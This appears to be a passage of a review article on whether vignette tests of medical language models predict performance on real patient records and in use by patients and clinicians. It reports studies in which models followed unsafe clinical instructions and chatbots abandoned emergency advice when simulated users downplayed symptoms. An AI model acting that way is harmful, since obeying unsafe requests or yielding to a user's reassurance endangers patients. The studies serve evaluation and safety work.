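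Nobody appears to have repeated the exact experiment on 2026 models. The closest follow-up is *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026). They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions without replacing it, and told five models to pick the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a wrong option least often (55% of the time) and Claude Opus 4.7 most often (81%). GPT-5.4 did so 64% of the time.

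DeepSeek R1 picked a wrong option 78% of the time in this test, although in the earlier one it correctly chose "None of the other answers" on 84% of questions. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but such a large difference suggests that models reject bad options much more readily when the list includes an option to reject the others. A prompt encouraging the models to abstain when uncertain cut the average rate of wrong picks from about 70% to 48%. It lowered accuracy on intact questions by only about one point for four of the five models, and by more for Grok 3.

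### A role or a reminder in the prompt

Many users begin a prompt by giving the model a professional role. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested the effect of this in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* They asked four models 26 yes-or-no questions about treatments that keep a damaged tooth's living tissue in place to avoid a root canal. Each model answered every question repeatedly over three days, with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist."

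The role seemed to change the kind of mistake some models made. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 3.7% of guideline-supported statements without the role and 10.2% with it. This kind of error could lead to an unnecessary root canal. Its rate of wrongly accepting statements stayed at 1.6%. DeepSeek-V3 made fewer errors of both kinds with the role.

None of these changes was statistically significant, and the counts are small. Gemini's percentages correspond to 4 and 11 wrong answers out of 108. The analysis counted nine answers to each question, so a change on a single question could account for the whole difference. The results are a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately, but they don't establish that the role caused the shift.

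In a much larger experiment at Mount Sinai, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*) tested the effect of adding a safety reminder to the prompt. They gave 20 models cases in which someone asked for something unsafe, such as going ahead without a patient's consent. Each case had four answer options, two that involved complying with the request and two that were safe. When the prompt included a reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety, potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%.

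That average combines two very different sets of cases. The rate fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in invented vignettes and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases built from real hospital discharge instructions. One of the discharge cases involved a patient due for repeat blood tests within a week, and the request was to skip the tests and the follow-up visit to reduce workload.

The reminder changed more than the wording. It pointed toward the right answers, because checking and escalating were among the safe options. The improvement shows that models choose more safely when told to, which is useful to a developer but is little evidence about shallow matching. An order from a superior is a better test because it doesn't make an unsafe act any safer. Orders had a small effect. Without the reminder, models made harmful choices 14.3% of the time under no pressure and 16.0% under orders. Because every case contained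 an unsafe request, the study can't show whether the reminder also made models refuse safe requests.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study that *Communications Medicine* published in September 2026. The study collected ten million responses from 20 models, but used only 601 cases. A safety reminder helped 19 of the models. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the model's choice varied, sometimes between safe and harmful options.

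### The same patient, described differently

Some details about a patient should change the advice. For example, Australia has separate vaccine rules for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients. So a test of bias has to vary details that are irrelevant to the decision.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran such a test because US doctors undertreat pain in minority patients. They gave 17 models written cases of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex. Some prompts stated these, and others implied them with a name, such as Todd Walsh or Lakisha Washington. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids.

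After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a reliable difference. Without that correction, about 70 would normally look significant by chance. The result is firmest for pain ratings, where the researchers could rule out average differences of more than one point. It is weaker for opioids, where a smaller first study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on them, the white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

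Young and Matthews's earlier work had seemed to show much more bias. When they swapped the patient's gender in emergency triage cases, five commercial models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their answers. But some might have changed without the swap. Young and Matthews cite another study in which six models changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when researchers repeated the same prompt. A tester should subtract this background rate, or at least report it, before attributing a change to the patient's gender.

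How patients express themselves may affect a model's score more than who they are. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite cases, swapping or removing the patient's gender or making the patient sound more emotional or less certain. Ten physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its accuracy fell by about ten points when patients used more emotional language.

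An emotional rewrite can change the clinical question, because a patient who sounds frightened by pain may have worse pain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. Average accuracy across all four kinds of rewrite still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

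The physicians' scores were stable partly because of how the researchers chose these cases, but that doesn't explain why the models got worse. Random variation probably doesn't explain it either, since it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. This is the best evidence here that models are sensitive to irrelevant wording, though all five models date from 2024 or 2025. A rewrite could also have made a case somewhat more urgent without changing a yes-or-no answer.

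A model that gives the same answer to every version of a vignette isn't always right to do so. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) turned vignettes into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then had a language model summarize them. The summaries changed clinicians' treatment decisions but not those of the tested models. A summary can leave out or play down clinical information, so the clinicians may have been right to decide differently.

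## Do vignette scores predict performance on real patient records?

Most tests of language models on guidelines use cases written or summarized for the test. Real records are longer, have gaps, and don't come with a question. In a detailed British test on such records, a model detected a problem far more often than it identified the right remedy. Few studies have tested the same models on both vignettes and records, so there is little evidence on whether vignette scores predict performance on records, and most of it suggests they don't predict it well.

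### What a vignette leaves out

The hardest version of the metformin vignette listed three drugs and eight test results. Real records are much longer. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) drew on the records of 2.1 million adults in northwest England. The average patient had 1,010 recorded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and the oldest entries dated from 1976. Most entries in a record like this are irrelevant to the decision at hand, and some are no longer true, but a vignette writer leaves such entries out.

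Patient records also omit information that a vignette would include. One record in the study, for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, showed no insulin prescription, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. A hospital was almost certainly already supplying her insulin, so it did not appear in her family doctor's system. Janiszewski and colleagues told models to treat any finding a vignette did not mention as absent, which is reasonable for a short case but dangerous for a patient record.

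Finally, a vignette's question indicates that there is a decision to make, and usually what it is about, whereas a model given a patient record has to identify the problem without that cue.

Test cases drawn from real patients still lack some of this if researchers summarize the records first. In *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, the models saw only clinical and pathology findings. The paper says these "idealized" conditions left out whether patients could get the drugs, what their insurance covered and what they wanted.

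### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run. It read each patient's coded record in date order, listed any medication problems that needed action, and proposed a remedy. It could not look anything up. An experienced clinician then read the record and the model's answer, marked each problem and the remedy, and noted anything the model missed.

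The team needed a clinician because the records did not contain a usable answer key. Doctors sometimes code whether a medication review found a problem, but patients' drugs changed within three months about as often after reviews that found a problem (30.8%) as after reviews that did not (30.2%).

The researchers chose 300 patients in three equal groups. Patients in the first group each had at least one known warning sign, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller prescribed to someone with a peptic ulcer. Those in the second had no warning sign but were similar to the first group in age, sex and number of drugs. Those in the third also had no warning sign, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers dropped 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, leaving 277.

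Two standard measures describe how well the model separated patients with a problem from those without one:

Sensitivity = patients with a problem whom the model flagged / all patients with a problem

Specificity = patients without a problem whom the model left alone / all patients without a problem

The clinician found a problem in 206 patients, and gpt-oss-120b flagged all of them, for a sensitivity of 100%. It did not flag 59 of the 71 patients without a problem, for a specificity of 83.1%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a model that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

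Neither measure shows whether the model found the right problem or knew what to do about it. On those standards it did much worse:

| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present, patient flagged | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Problem present, every problem correctly identified | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| Problem present, every problem and the remedy correct | 71 of 206 | 34.5% |
| No problem, patient left alone | 59 of 71 | 83.1% |
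| Entirely correct answer, all patients | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

The study's main figure, 46.9%, includes the 59 patients who needed no change. The model got everything right for only about a third of the patients who did need one.

This standard is strict, because even one missed or mistaken problem counts as a failure. The model did better when judged on a single known danger. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a warning sign was a real problem. The model identified that problem in 43 and proposed the right remedy in 40 (77%). These cases most resemble a guideline vignette, in which one rule applies to one patient. Much of the drop to 34.5% therefore probably comes from having to find every problem in a record and address them all together.

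The model also did worse with more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

### Why the remedies were wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds. Only 25 of the failures were factual errors. The other 153 were failures to account for the patient's circumstances or for how care works in practice.

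In 49 patients, the model applied standard guidance without regard to the person. One was a frail 80-year-old woman with coronary disease, heart failure and kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The model recommended restarting all four, which might have been right for someone younger and fitter. The clinician judged that stopping them had been appropriate end-of-life planning. The model's recommendation could have earned full marks on a vignette that listed only her heart conditions and was scored against the heart guidelines.

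The model made this mistake by following the general rule even though its prompt included the relevant exception. The prompt instructed it to consider whether a patient was receiving end-of-life care and stated that missing preventive drugs did not require action in very frail patients.

Another patient had heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and low blood pressure, and was taking several drugs that lower blood pressure. The model correctly recommended stopping one of them, but it chose nebivolol, which was probably also controlling the patient's heart rate. The clinician would have stopped amlodipine instead, because stopping nebivolol could have put the patient in hospital with a racing heart.

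Overconfidence was slightly more common, with 51 cases. In one, a 32-year-old woman was taking the contraceptive pill, and her record mentioned a pregnancy five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately. It should first have suggested checking whether she was still pregnant.

In 30 patients, the model got British prescribing practice wrong. It recommended that one woman stop her 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a duplicate of her 2.5 mg tablet. She needed both because no single tablet contains her intended dose of 3.75 mg. The prompt included an explanation that doctors often combine prescriptions for this reason.

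The model's factual errors included three about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. The model mistook it for a drug containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one patient, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. Looking the brand up in a drug database would prevent this kind of error.

In the last 23 failures, the model had a sensible goal but recommended an unsafe way to reach it. For example, a severely obese woman was taking a combined contraceptive pill that was unsuitable for her. The model recommended stopping it and then discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

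The six-to-one ratio depends partly on how the team classified the failures. "Overconfidence" includes nine cases in which the model missed a safety concern, such as the need for folic acid with methotrexate, and some of these could equally be gaps in knowledge. Even if all nine were counted that way, failures of context would still outnumber factual errors by about four to one.

The prompt may also have caused some of the overconfidence. It asked for specific actions and said that referring a patient to a specialist did not count unless the model stated what needed to happen. The researchers wrote it this way to keep the model from simply telling everyone to seek medical advice, and they acknowledge the side effect.

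### Harm ratings and limits

A clinician also rated how much harm each failure would cause if someone followed the advice without checking it. The clinician rated 48.3% of the failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as mild harm and 7.5% as moderate harm. In one failure, rated as potentially severe, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a drug that can be dangerous in heart failure, without considering that the patient might need it to control her heart rate. The clinician rated none of the failures as likely to cause death.

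These ratings are fairly reassuring, but the task may explain why. Normand and colleagues point out that adjusting long-term drugs offers fewer chances for disastrous errors than emergency care does. The ratings also don't measure how many of the errors a doctor would catch. By contrast, a trial in Nairobi clinics measured errors when clinicians made the decisions.

The most serious weakness of the study is that its only reviewer, a clinician, saw the model's answer while judging each patient. To estimate the effect, the team ran the model ten more times. The new runs matched the original for 96.4% of the patients it had flagged, but only 62.9% of those it had not. At those rates, a new run would agree with the clinician on whether a patient had a problem about 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw. The researchers treat this 7.9-point difference as the minimum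 effect of seeing the model's answer.

The perfect sensitivity is doubtful because a problem that both the model and the reviewer overlooked would not count as a miss. The specificity is also doubtful because it would be about 63% on a new run, by the same calculation.

The records also lacked free-text notes and letters, where a doctor might have explained why a drug was stopped or what the patient wanted. Some failures might disappear if the model could read these notes and letters, although it would then have more text to search.

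The 46.9% is not an estimate for ordinary patients because the sampling was deliberate. Using the 95 remaining patients from the last third of the sample, the team calculated that the model would flag 46.3% of adults who had no warning sign, and that the clinician would agree with about nine in ten of those flags. Flagging nearly half of all adults would create a lot of work for a family practice, even if most flags were justified.

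The team compared gpt-oss-120b with three other models, using an automated grader and a scale from 0 to 1. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459, ahead of the smaller gpt-oss-20b (0.334), Google's medical model MedGemma (0.239) and the general model MedGemma is based on (0.196). The comparison favors gpt-oss-120b because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on that model's answers. Another model that found a different but genuine problem could lose marks for it. The secure system that held the records also lacked the computing power to run the largest models, so the study can't show how the strongest models of 2025 or today's models would perform.

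### The same patients as reports and as summaries

*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what happens when someone tidies up the record first. It used the files of 80 patients at a Berlin heart center who had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's outlet valve. A team of heart specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and a replacement valve delivered through a catheter for 56. Nine models had to choose between the same two treatments for each patient.

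The models received either the original discharge letters and test reports or a short summary that doctors prepared from a template. The researchers tested both versions with and without a summary of the European guideline. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models agreed with the specialists.

| What the model received | Kappa of the best model |
|---|---|
| Original reports | 0.22 |
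| Original reports and guideline summary | 0.40 |
| Patient summary and guideline summary | 0.63 |

When given the original reports, most models recommended the catheter procedure too often, and some gave no usable answer for many patients. Adding the guideline helped DeepSeek-R1, the best model, but made little difference to the others. In one case, Google's PaLM 2 recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man, citing severe frailty and previous heart surgery, although he had neither and his surgical risk was very low.

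In an earlier study, Salihu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire with 14 key facts about each patient and found substantial agreement with specialists. Roeschl and colleagues got a similar result only when they gave the models summaries instead of the original reports. For these patients and models, a vignette test would have greatly overstated performance on the original reports.

The summaries may have contained more information than the original reports, as well as less clutter. Their template came from the form that the specialists filled in at their meeting, and the set of original reports did not include that form. Facts such as a calculated surgical risk score may therefore have been easier to find in the summaries, or missing from the reports. The reports were also in German, and the newest models tested were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the gap may be much smaller now.

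The researchers also wrote a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart, using facts that people had already extracted. The best models only matched it, even when they had the summaries, so most of the difficulty seems to be in extracting the facts from the record. The same group's 2026 study of heart risk scores supports this, because its largest gain came from telling the models how to find each item.

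### Lung cancer records from China

*LungCURE* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the records of 1,000 lung cancer patients in China, including scans, pathology and genetic reports. The models first had to work out the cancer's stage, which combines the size and spread of the tumor (T), the affected lymph nodes (N) and any distant metastases (M). An answer counted as correct only if all three were right.

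On a random subset of the Chinese-language cases, Qwen3.5-397B did best at 61.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 36.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.0%. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on each part was higher than its overall score, at 69.8% for T, 84.4% for N and 91.7% for M.

Hao and colleagues also scored the models' treatment plans against reference plans written by senior clinicians, who followed US and Chinese guidelines and worked from a structured list of facts, such as stage, tumor type, mutations and general fitness. *LungCURE* therefore tests whether a model can get from a real record to the plan that the guidelines imply. It doesn't compare the model's plan with the treatment chosen by the patient's own doctor, so it can't show how often the two would agree. When the models were tested in Chinese and given the correct stage, GPT-5.2 scored 33.3% for matching the recommended drugs and Grok 4 scored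 65.5%.

Some of the low scores come from trouble reading the documents. Grok 4 staged only 1.0% of the Chinese cases correctly from page images, but 41.5% after software converted the images to text. Converting the pages made little difference for most models, so the researchers argue that reasoning is the main bottleneck. That may be true on average, but it clearly isn't true of Grok 4.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* tested small models on all 1,000 cases. Its results suggest that a correct fact doesn't help unless the system uses it. Qwen2.5-7B staged only 0.1% of the Chinese cases correctly, but supplying the correct stage did not raise its drug score when it wrote treatment plans from a simple prompt (38.2% with the stage, 41.0% without). When fixed rules used the stage to choose the relevant part of the guideline, the score was 72.0% with the correct stage and 67.9% with the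 system's own estimate.

### Hospital diagnoses since 2024

The best-known early result on hospital records no longer shows what models can do. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and models derived from it on the records of 2,400 emergency patients at a US hospital who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. They chose these models because the data-use rules barred them from sending the records to OpenAI or Google.

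On 80 of these patients, when given all the information, the models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors. Their accuracy fell further when they had to request examinations and tests themselves. They often skipped tests that guidelines required and failed to recommend emergency operations. Llama 2 Chat labeled only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even though it was given the normal range.

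By November 2026, members of the same group had found that newer models did much better, correctly diagnosing 82% to 90% of patients when given all the information (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-Note-Extract*). The doctors in the 2024 study averaged roughly 88% to 93% on their smaller sample. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports about 96% for GPT-4o on the same four diseases, although its prompt listed those four as the only options.

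Schwethelm and colleagues also built a harder test, with 10,000 hospital admissions and 19 diseases, in which the model has to request each examination or test by name. The larger models still scored 82% to 88%. The smallest, Qwen3.5 2B, scored 51.3%, compared with 82.0% when it had all the information. The size of that drop is approximate because the two tests use different patients, but a score on complete cases alone would not have revealed it.

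These hospital records are tidier than the British ones and more like vignettes. Much of the information comes from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Schwethelm and colleagues note that these summaries may omit distracting findings and diagnoses that the doctors considered and rejected. The team also selected admissions that had enough evidence for a diagnosis.

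A model can also make the right diagnosis without doing everything else a case requires. On the 333 interactive tasks in *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time but met every requirement, including the necessary questions and actions, only 29.4% of the time. For *ClinEdge* (2026), clinicians picked real cases with a feature that they expected to mislead a model, so the results don't measure performance on ordinary patients. The best of seven systems passed 8 of the 32 cases. All seven failed the same 11, often by missing the same finding, so asking a second model would have been little protection.

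### How well vignettes predict

A vignette score could be useful for predicting how well a model will do on patient records, or at least which of several models will do best.

A hospital should expect a model to do worse on its records than on vignettes, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. Roeschl and colleagues found far lower agreement on original reports than on summaries of the same patients, and the British study found that recognizing a problem was much easier than resolving it. Neither study shows how much worse a current model would do on real records.

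The evidence on ranking is weaker and mixed. In the Berlin study, DeepSeek-R1 was among the best models with both the summaries and the original reports. But on Med Evidence Bench, the models that did best on written cases were often not the best on real laboratory reports.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* provides another comparison between vignettes and real records. With a single prompt, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.8% and 66.7% on *MedGUIDE*'s cancer vignettes. On the real lung cancer records, Qwen3-8B's treatment plans outscored Llama-3.1-8B's by 53.4 to 28.1 out of 100 in Chinese and by 49.6 to 43.1 in English. Similar vignette scores did not predict similar scores on real records here, but the tests use different scoring, and two small models can't establish a pattern.

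Results also depend heavily on which vignettes a tester picks. *AcuityBench* (2026) gave the same models two sets of doctor-written vignettes about how urgently patients needed care. Average accuracy was 59.6% on the first set and 72.2% on the second, which came from Mount Sinai. On real patients' Reddit posts it was 61.1%, so the first set would have predicted that figure to within 2 points, while the Mount Sinai set would have overestimated it by 11.

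## What changes when a patient or a clinician uses the model?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose what the model read and then marked its answer. In ordinary use, a patient or clinician chooses what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. Studies of both groups suggest that much good advice is lost at these two steps, and vignette scores don't measure that loss.

### Patients with a chatbot

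*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, starting from NICE summaries of common conditions, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the team combined their lists into an answer key. The cases ranged from a common cold to subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

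Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

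The team also gave each model the full scenarios directly. The table compares those results with the models' responses in conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, full scenario | Named one in conversation | Chose the right level of care, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

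The gap in naming conditions probably looks larger than it is. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favored longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because it has one right answer. The models alone averaged 56.3%, which is not very good given that they had the whole scenario. This was about 12 points higher than the best group of participants who used a model, and for Llama 3 the difference could have been due to chance.

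### Where the information was lost

Some of the drop happened before the model could give any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Part of the drop may simply reflect different questions, since the researchers had asked the models directly for a list of conditions, while a participant might only have asked what to do.

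Participants also left out of their final answers about half, possibly more, of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were on the list, slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Small omissions could greatly affect the model's advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as inconsistent advice, but only the first participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A good doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache began. A written vignette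 would have included this detail, so it could not have tested whether the model would ask.

The team also selected 236 MedQA exam questions about the same ten conditions and found almost no relationship between a model's score on a topic and how well people did with its help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old, and the figures can't show how people would do with GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, because these models already did that almost perfectly when given the full scenario. To improve on these results, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its main recommendation harder to miss. The participants were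 also healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms. Real patients can check where it hurts when a model asks, but they may be frightened or in too much pain to type.

### Can simulated patients replace real ones?

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o take the participants' place in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, far better than the real participants.

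The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A developer who relied on this simulation would have overestimated the chatbots and looked for their problems in the wrong scenarios.

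Simulation is more useful for finding failures that a single question can't reveal. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used it to test three health chatbots on WhatsApp: one about children's hearing in South Africa, one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one that screens people for a breathing program in India. Simulated patients tend to be unrealistically cooperative, so the team instructed theirs to show resistance. Local staff checked them against samples of real conversations. Each simulated user then talked with a chatbot for up to ten turns.

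The chatbots usually recognized an emergency at first, but many backed down when the user made it sound less serious without giving any new medical information. This happened with ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. In the Kenyan service, a woman who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that a few small movements could be normal. Initially, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. A vignette test that scored only the first answer would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

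Some failures came from the software around the model. One chatbot correctly raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, then closed the conversation when the user politely replied. After the team changed the prompts and the surrounding software, the Kenyan chatbot stuck to its advice in every scenario where the user played down symptoms. The South African chatbot improved less. It refused seven times to tell a parent that a child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

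These results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen with real users. The team chose difficult scenarios, added new ones between rounds and fixed the chatbots based on what it found, so the later scores don't come from a fresh test. The same Claude model played the users and judged the conversations. The researchers also work for the company that sells the simulation and for the organizations that run the chatbots. A developer still doesn't need a precise failure rate to fix a chatbot that explains away signs of an emergency.

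### When the model gives a doctor bad advice

Clinicians are better placed than patients to notice a model's mistakes, but they may also adopt them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of this risk, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented vignettes and could consult GPT-4o. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

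Doctors in the group with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the bad advice.

The trial compared bad advice with perfect advice, so it doesn't show whether a doctor with an unreliable model does worse than a doctor with none. The harm in practice also depends on how often the model is wrong, and the researchers set that rate themselves in the trial. A hospital could use the result to estimate the harm from each error, but it would need to measure the error rate on its own patients.

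Doctors can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who had a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Clinics in Kenya provided evidence on both mistakes and a set of vignettes to compare it with.

### Vignettes from Kenyan nurses

For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote cases based on their work. Fifty-one doctors answered them by hand, typically in 10 to 15 minutes each. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, answered a sample of 507 cases. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them.

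The models averaged 4.25 to 4.72 for agreement with guidelines, while the doctors averaged 2.86. The doctors scored lowest on avoiding omissions of critical information (2.58, compared with 4.16 to 4.68 for the models). They did about as well as the models at avoiding irrelevant content and demographic bias.

The comparison was unequal, as Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the doctors to advise a nurse as they normally would, which means leaving out what a nurse already knows. They told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines. The doctors' typical answer was 100 words, while the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. The extra length probably raised the models' scores and may also have revealed which answers came from a model. More than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience.

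The raters often disagreed, with weighted kappas between 0.07 and 0.55 for the doctors' answers and between -0.10 and 0.40 for the models'. Such low agreement makes it hard to rank the models. The gap between models and doctors is too wide to be explained by inconsistent rating, but some of it surely comes from the different instructions. The safest conclusion is that the models could produce detailed advice that experienced Kenyan physicians considered sound.

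### A second opinion in 15 clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when clinicians received such advice during real visits. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, had built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records. Whenever a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o read the record and returned a color. Green meant no concerns, yellow offered optional advice, and red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge. The prompt included a summary of the relevant guidelines, so the model did not have to rely on what it had learned in training.

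Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Most were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. The error figures come from a random sample of 5,666 visits, which 108 physicians rated without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The table shows results for the main period, March 1 to April 18, 2025. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

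| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to rule out chance. The software recorded red warnings for both groups but displayed them only to the AI group, whose visits that month ended with an unresolved red warning almost as often as the other group's. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how their response to warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The model was the same throughout,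 so testing it alone could not have predicted this improvement.

Some of the measured benefit may reflect better notes instead of better care. The raters saw only what the clinician had written, so a clinician who asked an important question but didn't record the answer could have received a low rating. By the end of the study, the AI group's notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for the other group. But the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group, which longer notes don't easily explain.

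Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one, so the direction of the result is fairly believable, but the error rates are much less certain. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

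Patients reported little difference. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% answered the call, and most people in both groups had recovered, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. Patients' reactions can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

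### The later randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial in 16 Penda clinics to test whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomized 103 clinical officers, followed their patients for 14 days, and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

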